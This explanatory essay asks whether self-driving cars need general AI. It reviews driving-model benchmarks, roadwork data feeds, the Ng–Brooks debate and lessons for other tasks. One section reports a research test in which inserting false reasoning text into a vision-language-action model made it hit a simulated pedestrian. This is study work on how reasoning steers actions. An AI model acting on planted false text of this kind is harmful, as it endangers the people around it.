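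Models with and without language have similar published scores. Among six early entries that Xu and colleagues compare, the three without a language model scored 7.54, 7.72 and 7.78, and the three with one scored 7.56, 7.74 and 7.99. The best of these, Poutine, was also trained with the test's own score as its reward, so language may not explain its lead. By October 2026, RAP, which uses no language model, had reached 8.04, and DriveMA, a vision-language-action model, had reached 8.08. Seo and Joa had got 8.14 from NVIDIA's newer Alpamayo 1.5. A lead of 0.1 is small on a scale from 4 to 10, and the test can't show whether it comes from avoiding a few disasters or from slightly neater paths.

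In closed-loop simulation, the model controls a simulated car, so its choices change what it meets next and its errors can build up. Waymo compares a replayed log to stepping into a video, because the surrounding traffic doesn't react to the car. NVIDIA's simulator redraws the camera images as the car moves, but in the Alpamayo-R1 tests the other road users still followed their recorded paths. Such a test can show that a car leaves the road or hits something, but not how well it negotiates with a driver who reacts.

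Driving on real roads is the most convincing test, but rare scenes take a long time to appear. NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 drove through complex city traffic without human intervention, but doesn't give the mileage. Waymo's fleet has driven enough miles to encounter rare scenes, but it seems no one has published a comparison of its driving with the VLM on and off. Eleven months after Waymo described the VLM, its cars were still driving between cones into closed freeway lanes, so the design doesn't guarantee that a car responds correctly to a row of cones.

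### With and without the written reasons

Several researchers have tested the same kind of model with and without its written reasons:

| Model | Test | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMMA | Replayed logs | Baseline | 6.7% better |
| Alpamayo-R1 | Replayed logs, hard scenes | 0.99 m error | 0.87 m error |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 75 simulated scenes | Left the road in 17% | Left the road in 11% |
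| Alpamayo 1.5 | 358 replayed scenes | Error score 1.13 | Error score 1.17 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 300 simulated scenes | Passed 243 | Passed 252 |

Hwang and colleagues also tested the parts of EMMA's reasoning separately and in combination. Describing the weather and road made no difference to the planned path. Listing the important objects improved the path by 1.5 percent, and choosing a driving decision improved it by 3 percent. The best combination gave the full 6.7 percent improvement.

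NVIDIA trained two versions of a small Alpamayo-R1 on the same clips, one with the car's path alone and one that also had written reasons for the path. Adding the reasons cut the error by 12 percent on hard scenes and by about 5 percent on more ordinary ones, as we would expect if reasons help most in unusual situations. But another version, which learned only to label its manoeuvres and not to give their causes, got about half of the improvement on the hard scenes.

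The simulated results for Alpamayo-R1 are less impressive. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 percent, which NVIDIA reports as a 25 percent reduction. The test had 75 scenes, so the difference is about one scene, well within the margin of error. The distance between problems that were the car's own fault hardly changed. The better model drove only about 500 metres between problems of any kind, although NVIDIA had picked these scenes for their difficulty.

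Seo and Joa didn't retrain Alpamayo 1.5. At each step of refining the path, they computed one adjustment with the reasons and one without, then combined them:

    adjustment = without + w × (with − without)

When w is 0, the reasons have no effect; when it is 1, the model works as NVIDIA built it; and when it is 2, the reasons count double. On replayed logs, the model did slightly better with its reasons removed, and better still with them at half strength. In simulation, removing them led to nine more failures, and at-fault collisions rose from 13 to 21. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a difference of nine or more failures about one time in three. Seo and Joa also trained a small controller to choose the strength at each step, which raised the number of passes to 262.

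NVIDIA's test of Alpamayo-R1 measures everything a model gains by learning to write reasons. Seo and Joa's test of Alpamayo 1.5 measures only what the reasons add while the car is driving, because the model keeps whatever it learned from them in training. The gain looks larger and more consistent in NVIDIA's test, which suggests that much of the benefit comes during training.

Hwang and colleagues found no significant difference in quality when EMMA wrote its path before its reasons instead of after them. Reasons that come after the path can't have guided it, so learning to produce them must have improved the model in some other way, perhaps by drawing its attention to the objects that matter. They report this finding in one sentence, without giving figures, but if it holds for rare scenes, a car could leave out the reasons and avoid the delay of writing them.

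### Whether the reasons cause the action

A model could write sensible reasons for its path but choose the path on other grounds. Researchers can test this by changing the reasons, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the path changes.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) at Uber used a driving simulator to test whether a model's written text affects its driving. They began with ORION, a vision-language-action model (VLA) whose code the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi publishes. ORION's written decisions agreed closely with its driving. But when the researchers inserted text that had previously accompanied braking, shuffling its words barely changed the effect. Replacing the text with the word "depicts" repeated over and over slowed the car nearly twice as much. ORION's text therefore affects its path, but not through what the text means.

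Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of statements. On an empty road, a false statement that a car was in the way left it 20 metres behind its normal position after six seconds. Because it responded to meaning, a false statement could also cause a collision. When Nguyen and colleagues put a pedestrian near the kerb, the car normally stopped every time, but after they inserted a statement that the road was clear, it hit the pedestrian in all four trials. The false statement made no difference when the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane.

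These tests used a simulator whose images look unlike Alpamayo's training data. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this probably weakened the model's vision and made it rely more on the text, so the effects may be smaller on real images.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on real recordings. They changed each model's stated decision, for example from left to right, and subtracted the effect of merely rewording it. Changing the meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's path 14 to 19 percent as far as blanking out the cameras did. For ORION and AutoVLA, another research model, deleting the text or replacing it with filler had a larger effect than changing its meaning.

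Blanking the cameras removes nearly everything a driver needs, so it should change a car's path much more than altering one sentence of its reasoning, even if the car does rely on that reasoning. The two teams' results for Alpamayo 1.5 are therefore compatible, because the reasoning can influence the car's path even though the images matter much more.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether each model's path went in the direction its written explanation gave. AutoVLA's did in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset, but Alpamayo 1.5's did in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. The test suits Alpamayo poorly, because many of its explanations concern small shifts within a lane, and the test used the side on which the path ended. A car that moves slightly left on a road bending right still ends up on the right. Measuring the shift from the centre of the lane would be fairer.

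The worst case is a model whose driving follows its stated reasons when those reasons are wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 repeatedly got stuck on an empty suburban road in Uber's simulator, and its reasons mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced these reasons with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time. In scenes with pedestrians, the two Alpamayo models mentioned objects that weren't there in 3 to 21 percent of cases, and ORION did in 60 to 72 percent. These errors matter less to ORION's driving because the meaning of its text has so little effect on it, but for the same reason nobody can rely on the text to explain what the car did.

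Better explanations don't necessarily mean better driving either. When NVIDIA rewarded a version of Alpamayo-R1 only for the quality of its explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the paths got slightly worse and matched the explanations less often. Adding a reward for paths that matched the explanations reversed both declines. All this favours treating a VLM's output as a hint and checking the path separately, as Waymo does.

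### Whether driving data would do as well

A general-purpose model usually comes with more training data, more computing power and more detailed labels, and any of these might explain its results.

EMMA most clearly separates the benefit of general training from that of more driving data, though only on ordinary driving. On nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, a version trained from scratch had an average error of 0.37 metres. Starting from Gemini reduced the error to 0.32, and adding Waymo's private driving data reduced it to 0.29. But a very simple network that uses only the car's recent motion, with no camera images, did nearly as well, with an error of 0.35. Results on nuScenes are therefore a poor guide to how a model would handle rare scenes such as fires and floods.

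On another Waymo test, EMMA trained on the public data was less accurate five seconds ahead than Wayformer, a specialised prediction model. EMMA was more accurate only with the private data, which Wayformer didn't get. But Wayformer had the advantage of lidar and hand-checked maps, so neither result compares the two models on equal terms.

NVIDIA's results suggest that more driving data is not always a good substitute. Going from 100,000 to 500,000 clips cut a small model's error by 13 percent, but a further increase to two million cut it by less than 1 percent. NVIDIA kept the amount of training fixed, which limits how much extra clips can help. Still, labels that give the reasons for an action may be a cheaper way to improve the model than adding clips.

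All these models are small enough, or nearly small enough, to run in a car. The published Alpamayo models have about ten billion parameters, while the largest general models have trillions. The smaller models' mistakes therefore show what to expect from models that current cars can run, but not how a much larger model would respond to a burning car.

### A requirement or a convenient tool

If better tests confirm that general-purpose models make cars safer in rare scenes, that would support Mitchell's view that cars have lacked everyday knowledge. It wouldn't show that a car needs general intelligence, because other approaches might also work. Showing that would require finding rare scenes that cars with a general model handle and specialised cars keep failing, however much driving data and engineering they get. On Waymo's long-tail dataset, RAP scores within 0.1 of the best VLA, so the results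 don't show such a gap, but the test is too forgiving to rule one out.

General knowledge can also help build a self-driving car without being in the car itself. If engineers use a large model to train a small one to avoid fires, the car may end up with only the knowledge that concerns driving. Engineers themselves have general intelligence, but that doesn't mean the driving software they write must have it. A model with domain training can even outperform a broader one. After extra training on physical scenes that included driving, NVIDIA's seven-billion-parameter model scored 66 percent on a set of driving questions, compared with 60 percent for GPT-4V, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI.

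The best argument for keeping a general model in the car is that a small Student may handle only the kinds of scene covered in its training by the Teacher. If new kinds keep appearing, as Marcus and Koopman expect, that training will have missed some of them. A general model might work out a response while driving, but a car without one would have to stop and get help from a person.

To test this directly, researchers could remove every fire from the driving data and the Student's training data, then run three cars through simulated fires: one with a specialised planner, one with a distilled Student and one with the large model giving advice. They would repeat this with floods, parades and other unusual scenes. If only the car with the large model drove safely, and more driving data without those scenes didn't help the others catch up, that would be evidence that a car needs broad knowledge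 while driving to handle unfamiliar scenes safely. If the Student did nearly as well, broad knowledge would be a convenient way to build a good driving system, but the system itself could stay narrow.

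## Changing roads and worksites to suit driverless cars

Engineers can make a machine flexible enough to handle varied conditions, or they can simplify the conditions so that a less flexible machine can cope. Autor drew this distinction in 2014 and called the second approach "environmental control". Robots can fit windscreens on a car assembly line because every car arrives in the same position. People still do the job in repair shops because the cars and the damage vary. Autor thought Google's car also relied partly on environmental control, since it followed a detailed map that people had prepared in advance. Public agencies could go further and change the roads so that cars meet fewer surprises.

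### The argument between Ng and Brooks

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and former Baidu executive whose fund invested in self-driving cars, argued for something like this in 2018. A reporter for The Verge asked him whether driving systems could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick. Ng thought many could at a crosswalk. But he wanted the industry to work with government "to ask people to be lawful and considerate" instead of building AI for every such case.

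Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, objected that companies had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and eliminate traffic deaths, but that every bystander would now need training. He wrote that if governments could change behavior by asking, they should ask people to stop driving drunk, which would save lives today. He added that driverless trains are safe because glass walls and separate tracks keep people out of their way. Marcus made the same comparison in the Los Angeles Times (2018), arguing that if driverless cars are safe only when separated from pedestrians and human drivers, we already have that technology in trains.

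Ng replied that people had always adapted to new kinds of transport. They learned to stay off railway lines and to drive carefully near school buses. But trains run on their own tracks, whereas driverless cars use the streets that people have to cross every day.

Ng and Brooks disagreed less than this exchange suggests. In an earlier essay for Wired, summarised by Highways Magazine, Ng and his colleague Yuanqing Lin asked mainly for changes by the people who run the roads. Road crews would carry wireless beacons or apps, builders would file their plans in advance, and emergency vehicles would signal to cars electronically. Brooks wrote in the comments under his post that cities would have to change and people would have to adapt, but over decades.

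### What each change would remove

The most developed measure is a live list of roadworks in a common format. The U.S. Department of Transportation (DOT) backs one, the Work Zone Data Exchange, partly to get this information into automated vehicles. States join voluntarily. U.S. DOT Volpe Center's *Enhanced Work Zone Data Exchange Program Improves Roadway Safety* (2026) reports 40 active feeds in June 2026. A car with access to the list can take another road, or expect the closure before it reaches the first cone.

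Plans change on the night of the work, so equipment at the site can also report lane closures. An arrow board is a large panel with a flashing arrow that directs drivers out of a closed lane. A connected one also transmits its position and the arrow's direction. Oregon already listed planned construction online but lacked live information on closed lanes. So Wang, Louis and colleagues (2025), in *Piloting Smart Work Zone Technologies to Provide Real-Time Lane Closure Information*, tested a connected board along with beacons marking the start and end of the worksite. Connected cones work similarly.

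Better road markings and signs reduce perception errors. The 2023 edition of the US manual on traffic signs and markings is the first with a part on automated vehicles. It recommends, for example, lines at least six inches wide on freeways and electronic signs that refresh fast enough to look steady to a camera. How much such changes help depends on the car's design. Brad Templeton, a blogger who once worked with Google's self-driving team, writes in *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* that worn markings helped Google's car, because its map recorded every crack and jagged edge.

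A dedicated lane would keep out human drivers who cut in, but ladders could still fall off trucks. The car would also still have to enter and leave the lane. In 2020 Michigan announced a plan for a lane for connected and automated vehicles on Interstate 94 between Detroit and Ann Arbor. The first pilot covered about three miles and stayed open to ordinary traffic. Brooks once expected a major city to remove human drivers from a district by the early 2030s, but in 2026 called that forecast too optimistic because no city, except perhaps Singapore, had considered the idea.

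China has put more effort into roadside sensors. In 2024 its government chose 20 cities and groups of cities to test systems that link cars with roadside equipment and shared computers. When a bus blocks a car's view of a pedestrian, a camera or lidar on a pole can detect her and send the car her position, but the car still has to predict what she will do.

Since July 2026, California officials have been able to send a company an electronic boundary around an emergency area, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. A car outside the boundary doesn't need to recognise the emergency or interpret police tape or fire hoses. But someone has to draw the boundary first, and a car already inside has to find a way out.

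### A night-time closure, from permit to first car

*Guidance for Incorporating Work Zone Data within Traffic Management Operations* (Knickerbocker, Ravichandra-Mouli and Bogati, 2024) compared official lists of worksites with signals from connected arrow boards. One of its examples, a short job in Colorado, shows how much a plan can leave out.

Before roadwork begins, the road agency approves the stretch of road and the hours, and usually the direction and lanes. The Colorado listing ran from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. A robotaxi operator with that information could route its cars around the site all night.

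The boards first signalled a lane closure at 2:17 a.m., more than four hours after the listed start time, and stopped at 2:36. They signalled another from 3:50 to 4:09. The two closures were 0.8 and 2.4 miles from the worksite's listed starting point. By this record, traffic lost a lane for 38 minutes out of eight hours, although the crew may also have used boards that didn't report.

Suppose a robotaxi reaches the site at 2:18. The plan gave it hours of notice of a possible closure somewhere in the next few miles. A live signal could give it the exact location, but might well not reach it in time. *Real-Time Integration of Arrow Board Messages into Traveler Information Systems Evaluation* (Roelofs, Schroeder and Helgeson, 2020) reports that in a Minnesota trial, messages took 83 seconds on average, and 459 at worst, to get from the equipment supplier's feed to the state's road-condition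 system. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels 1.5 miles in 83 seconds and more than eight miles in 459.

Even with a perfect signal, the car would have to rely on its own perception once it reached the worksite. An arrow board marks where a closure starts but not where it ends. The crew may have set out only half the cones. A worker may step out from behind a truck, a truck may pull out of the closed lane at walking pace, or a flagger may wave traffic onto the shoulder. A cone may still be lying in the road after the arrow board is switched off.

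### Coverage, accuracy and cost

Iowa has required contractors to use connected arrow boards since 2021, so its data is nearly complete. Knickerbocker and colleagues found that boards in Iowa were near a listed worksite for only 31 percent of the time they were on, or 60 percent on state roads. The figure was 11 percent in Wisconsin and 1 percent in Colorado, but those results came from one manufacturer's boards, and Colorado's list was experimental. Some boards were probably flashing in storage yards, so the lists' true coverage may be a little better.

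The listed times were also unreliable. Where Iowa's staff had linked a board to a listed worksite, the board came on an average of 290 minutes before the listed start and was about a mile before the listed location. An early start is more dangerous for a car than the late one in Colorado, because the car would meet a closure on a road its data showed as clear.

Using arrow boards instead of the plans requires software to work out which road each board is on, because a board reports only a single point. Across 18 states, a search within 25 feet of each board found no road in 59 percent of cases, and a search within 500 feet found more than one road in 89 percent. Iowa left the linking to control-room staff, who often skipped short closures because linking them took too long. In their best month, they confirmed only 1.7 percent of listed closures, though many of the rest would not have used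 an arrow board.

Minnesota automated the process. Roelofs and colleagues traced 141 messages through every system and found that 87 percent kept the same position to within 200 feet. All 141 gave the correct lane, but this is little evidence of accuracy because the researchers had used the arrow's direction to match the messages. The clearest benefit was that control-room staff learned of short closures that nobody had previously entered.

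Connected arrow boards are cheap. U.S. DOT's *Minnesota DOT Uses Connected Arrow Boards to Improve Traveler Information* puts the cost of Minnesota's 20 boards at $16,560 a year, or about $830 per board. Roadside sensors cost far more. A 2024 plan for Beijing budgeted about 9.9 billion yuan to equip roughly 6,000 junctions, or about 1.6 million yuan each.

There seems to be no published trial of how much these feeds reduce driverless cars' mistakes at worksites. Pennsylvania got $8.4 million in federal money to test automated vehicles at worksites, according to PennDOT's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Demonstration Project*. Waymo's freeway incidents provide some indirect evidence. The closures its cars entered in Phoenix in April 2026 were all planned, so a complete list could have kept the cars away. Waymo then improved its awareness of freeway closures, but seven cars entered closed lanes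 near San Francisco on May 18. It made further improvements in June, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. It isn't clear whether the later closures were on any list.

### Who pays, and what happens when the data is wrong

Templeton's "first law of robocars" is that developers shouldn't change the infrastructure. A car that depends on altered roads can drive only where a local government has altered them, and governments move slowly. He still wants road crews to log their work with a phone app, because the app costs very little and the car can drive without it.

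Worksite data also helps human drivers, which gives the public a reason to pay for it. About 850 people died in crashes at American worksites in 2024, according to the U.S. DOT Volpe Center. *Use of Smart Work Zone Technologies for Improving Work Zone Safety*, published by the National Academies, reports benefits of 2.1 to 10 times the cost, though from a limited number of studies. A dedicated lane is harder to justify because it takes road space from everyone else.

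If a list of road closures is out of date, the car may make a needless detour around a closure that has ended or arrive too fast at one that has begun. A sensible rule is for the car to take extra care where a closure is listed and no less than its usual care elsewhere.

Developers may find that rule hard to keep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's own software misses one closure in 100 and the feed omits one in ten. If these failures are independent, the car is unprepared for one closure in 1,000. But if the developers come to trust the feed and let the software worsen to one miss in ten, the car is unprepared for one closure in 100, the same as with the original software and no feed. When the network fails, every car in the fleet will then miss one closure in ten until service is restored. The failures may also be linked, since a crew that rushes out at night to mend a burst pipe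 may neither log the work nor set out enough cones.

### Fairness to people on foot

Governments have changed pedestrians' behavior for the benefit of cars before. The historian Peter Norton told the Los Angeles Times that jaywalking became a crime in most of the United States because carmakers lobbied for it in the early 1920s, largely to prevent speed limits and other rules that might have hurt sales. Streetsblog USA (2018) accused self-driving companies of trying to shift blame in the same way after an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona that March. She was walking a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software had dismissed the detection as a probable false alarm. If pedestrians had kept to crosswalks, Uber might have taken longer to discover the fault.

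Supporters of public education campaigns can point to Germany, which ran them after a spate of jaywalking deaths in the 1960s. Pedestrian deaths there fell from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. The campaigns may have helped, but cars, roads and emergency medicine also improved a great deal over that period.

Asking road crews to log a closure is much fairer than asking pedestrians to take on a similar duty. The crews are at work, have training and already put out signs, while pedestrians include four-year-olds, who can't do it, and drunk people walking home, who probably won't.

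### How much of the tail these measures reach

Feeds and orders work best for scenes that somebody in authority plans or controls. Marcus's parade would normally need a permit, so a city could list it. A contractor could log wet concrete, and a school bus could transmit a signal when its stop arm is out. The Volpe Center has been preparing data formats for incidents and weather, and these might extend the approach to flooded roads.

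None of this helps a driverless car deal with a softball, a snowman or a motorcyclist who has just fallen off, or with the first minutes after a crash, when a passer-by may be directing traffic. Nobody seems to have measured what share of surprises a feed could cover in principle. Judging by Iowa's figures, it would probably miss many of the planned ones in practice.

If a car can pass worksites safely only when a feed lists them, its software lacks something that human drivers have, since people drive past unlisted worksites every night. That supports what Marcus and Cummings say about current systems. But it weakens the claim that safe driving requires general intelligence, because a narrow machine could then drive safely on a road that people have prepared for it. Human drivers need prepared roads too, which is why we paint lines and put up traffic lights.

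Road workers also take over some of the reasoning the car would otherwise have to do. They use common sense when they decide where to put the cones and remember to log the closure. A car that must be able to drive anywhere can't rely on this. If nobody has logged the closure, the car has to infer from three cones and a parked truck that people may be working around the bend.

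## What driving implies for other open-ended tasks

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls attending a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. Nearly forty years of work on driving have followed, and people use that record to forecast progress in the rest of AI. Some expect other jobs to take just as long. Others are encouraged that a car can now do an open-ended job without being able to do anything else.

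### Driving as a lower bound

In the comments under his 2019 post, Brooks reduced his argument about general intelligence to the claim that anything that includes driving must take at least as long to build as a self-driving system. This applies to general intelligence only if general intelligence includes driving. People would disagree, for example, about whether to call a model general if it matched people at every desk job but couldn't drive because it needed several seconds to react.

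Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years is a weaker part of the argument. A commenter found an interview in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over the next 30 to 50 years. Brooks replied that Urmson meant Level 5. But the speed of a phase-in depends on factories and money as well as technical ability, so a machine may be able to drive anywhere long before most cars are driverless.

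The argument also assumes that advances elsewhere in AI won't speed up progress on driving. If researchers soon built general AI by working on something other than driving, that AI could drive, so self-driving would arrive early too. Slow progress on driving therefore can't show that general AI is far off, only that no machine can yet do everything people do, since none can drive everywhere people can.

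### Slow practice and costly mistakes

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, use driving as an example of how hard real jobs are for AI. They estimate the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. They call self-driving "child's play" compared with that, since rats and goldfish have learned rudimentary versions of it. Yet by 2023 it had already taken far longer than almost anyone predicted.

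Allyn-Feuer and Sanders attribute much of the delay in self-driving to slow practice. The game-playing program AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, because a move takes very little computation and a simple function identifies the winner. A car company has to run a fleet and wait for things to happen. It can also use a simulator, but a good simulator needs a good model of reality, which is a large part of what the car has to learn. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think many important jobs have the same long tail of rare situations and slow practice.

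This explains driving well but contributes little to their forecast. They multiply ten probabilities to get 0.4 percent. Driving is mainly relevant to two of them: a 60 percent chance that someone invents the necessary algorithms, and a 40 percent chance that AI learns to do jobs faster than people learn them. If both were certain, the result would still be only 1.7 percent. The rest of their pessimism comes from factors such as computing costs, robot bodies, chip factories and wars.

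Karpathy draws a similar lesson from his years at Tesla. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the gap between a demonstration and a product is largest where failure has serious consequences, which is why driving needed its march of nines. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, says a working demonstration is at most 1 percent of the work, according to Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*. Waymo met its first goals, which included driving 100,000 miles, in about a year and a half, but took about 15 years to build its present service.

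Karpathy expects the same gap in serious software, where one mistake can leak millions of people's personal details. Patel raised three objections. Much of the work on driving went into perception and basic common sense, which today's models may already have. A car also has to respond immediately, which limits the size of its model. Finally, another copy of a model costs far less than another car.

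Karpathy largely accepted the last two, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than the physical world. He wasn't sure how much language models can provide without extra work, because they still have many gaps. The driving tests support his doubt, since Alpamayo 1.5 could write fluent reasons for its driving and still get stuck over speed bumps that weren't there.

### What made driving tractable

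The more hopeful lesson is that AI could bring large benefits without becoming general. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this. Their examples of advances that would still fall short of their target include self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and replace every professional driver.

But engineers didn't build a narrow machine that could handle everything on the road. They made the job smaller, and several features of driving helped them:

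- Crashes are easy to recognise, and there are records of how often people have them.
- Most decisions play out within seconds, so the car doesn't have to carry out a plan over weeks.
- The car can usually stop without hurting anyone.
- The operator chooses the streets, speeds and weather.
- People elsewhere can advise a car that is stuck.

Self-driving systems can also learn from human drivers. Drago Anguelov, a vice president at Waymo, pointed out in a talk quoted by strangecosmos that the company's cars record other people driving. Some other kinds of robot have no comparable source of examples.

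Self-driving has also been expensive to develop. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put spending at about $100 billion over a decade and the possible market at $2 trillion (per year, judging by their arithmetic). If a job's market were a thousandth that size, repaying the same investment would take 50 years of its entire revenue. The next task should cost less, because much of the $100 billion went to companies that failed and later developers can start from better models. Still, building a separate system for a job makes sense only if the market is large or development is cheap.

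Even a perfect driving system may not replace a whole job. Computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make this point in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), citing Karen Levy's research on truckers. Truckers also inspect the vehicle twice a day, secure the load, make repairs and deal with customers, all of which will be harder to automate than highway driving.

### Home robots and medical diagnosis

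Two other tasks that people often compare with driving share only some of these features:

| Feature | Driving | Home robots | Medical diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of error | Crashes per mile | Injuries and breakages, seldom recorded for people | The right answer may emerge late |
| Length of a decision | Seconds | Seconds to keep balance, much longer for a chore | Minutes for a scan, weeks for an illness |
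| Safe stop | Usually | Difficult for a walking robot | Pass the case to a doctor |
| Limits on use | Roads, speeds and weather | One chore, but in very varied homes | One kind of scan or disease |
| People on call | Occasional advice | An operator who controls the robot | A doctor who checks the result |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) argues that humanoid robots are much harder than self-driving cars. A car has three main controls, while a humanoid has about 80 joints. That comparison is a little unfair, because the hard part of self-driving is interpreting the road, not turning the wheel. His point about stopping is stronger. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power, but a walking robot without power may fall on somebody. One of his companies made robot arms whose motors acted as brakes when the power went off. He says nobody has yet invented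 an equivalent for a robot that balances.

Remote staff would also do far more for home robots than they do for self-driving cars. According to Brooks, humanoid robot companies' current plans for homes all involve a person operating the robot remotely, whereas Waymo's staff only advise a car that drives itself. Brooks adds that the "homes" in demonstrations are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody around.

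Yet a company that Brooks co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. A robot vacuum does one job on the floor, can stop anywhere, and does little harm if it misses some crumbs. Lifting an elderly person out of bed has none of these advantages. A robot that stops halfway, for example, leaves the person suspended in midair.

Diagnostic software can stop more easily than a self-driving car, because it can leave a scan to a doctor when it is unsure. This only works if the software detects that it is unsure, and it gets no warning when it misses a tumour, much as the Cruise car got none about wet concrete. If a doctor has to check every scan anyway, the software saves less work.

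In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that by 2023 American regulators had approved about 200 algorithms, but there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. They quote Kevin Fischer, who built an AI company in the field. He wrote that a radiologist can recognise a rare condition after seeing it once, and that nobody knew how to make a model do that. Hospitals also differ so much that software developed in one may not work in another. Self-driving cars have similar trouble with rare events and new cities, but a Waymo car passes hundreds of human drivers it can learn from on an ordinary drive, and radiology software has no such supply of examples.

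Errors are harder to measure too. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test data partly gave away the answer. Driving tests can have a similar flaw, as the route commands in Waymo's long-tail dataset show. But a company soon finds out whether its cars crash on the road, while a hospital may not learn for weeks that a diagnosis was wrong.

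### What sets the pace of adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think the need for safety delayed self-driving cars. Better software lets cars drive in harder conditions, and the company uses the better data from those drives to improve the software again, but it can't safely expand very fast from one round to the next. They expect AI to spread slowly in other high-stakes work for the same reason.

Narayanan argues in slides for a talk that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption also slows invention. A Berkman Klein Center notice (2026) describes a related proposal by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues to measure an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind.

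Driving is better evidence about safety than about institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor say regulation has played only a small, helpful role in the industry. They also argue that safer companies did better commercially, since Waymo leads while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit are gone. This explanation is plausible for Cruise, which lost its permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But they compare only four companies, and better technology could have made Waymo both safer and more successful.

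Self-driving cars also spread slowly because manufacturers have to build each one. Diagnostic software doesn't have this limit, since a hospital can install another copy without waiting for a factory, yet it had replaced few doctors by 2023. This suggests that safety and institutions slow adoption even when manufacturing doesn't, though poor results in real hospitals must explain some of the delay.

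oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor understate its overall impact. Both could be right, because a technology can be slow to enter operating theatres and still change office work quickly.

### Answers that can be checked

The biggest difference between driving and many other tasks is that a driver can't try again after making a mistake. If a program solves a problem half the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts will all fail only about once in a thousand times. If a checker can reliably recognise a correct answer, the program needs only one success. A car that handles a stopped school bus correctly half the time gets only one attempt at each bus, and a failure could injure children.

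*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by the AI evaluator METR, gives rough estimates of the length of task that AI systems complete half the time. For Tesla's Full Self-Driving, this length was doubling about every 20 months, while on software and reasoning tasks it doubled every two to six months. Over two years, doubling every 20 months multiplies the length by 2.3, and doubling every four months multiplies it by 64. METR warns that individual results are noisy, but the gap is large.

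AI has continued to improve on checkable tasks. In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. In mathematics, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Software can check a formal proof line by line, so a wrong attempt wastes only computing time.

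Not all software work is like this. A test can show within seconds that a program gives the right output, but a security flaw may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across valuable tasks, and notes that completing an eight-hour test task doesn't mean a model can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

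### How the forecasts fared

Early forecasts about driving were mostly too optimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 31, made between 1940 and 2023, and mark 27 as wrong and four as undecided. They count a forecast as right only if self-driving became widespread or went on sale, so a looser standard would count a few as right. Brooks tracked 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true by his strict standard.

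The sceptics also made some mistakes. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. At the start of 2025 he wrote that Waymo had something that looked and felt like one in San Francisco, eight years early, though it used remote helpers and had less flexible drop-offs. His forecast that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028 looks much more likely to hold.

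Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted in 2023 that AI drivers would match human quality and cost even by 2043. Waymo's injury record already meets the standard for quality within its operating limits, though Karpathy still thought the service uneconomical in October 2025. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also took Waymo's $30 billion valuation as a sign of investors' pessimism, but by January 2026 Waymo was considering a share sale at a valuation of around $100 billion. They did write in a footnote that commercial success this decade wouldn't surprise them. Their forecast for general AI runs to 2043, so it's too early to judge.

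Karpathy's warning about demonstrations has held up for cars, but driving has been a less reliable guide to software. In the same interview, he said coding agents still felt to him like elementary-school students, and their measured abilities have grown very quickly since.

### Which tasks resemble driving

A narrow system can probably learn an open-ended task if its errors show up quickly, its decisions span a short time, it can stop safely, and its operator can choose the cases and provide help. If mistakes are also serious and impossible to undo, going from a demonstration to a dependable service is likely to be slow and expensive, as it was for cars. By these criteria, a warehouse robot that people can stop and redirect is more like a robotaxi than a robot carer is. The history of driving is a poor guide to how fast a program will improve when it can easily check its answers and try again.

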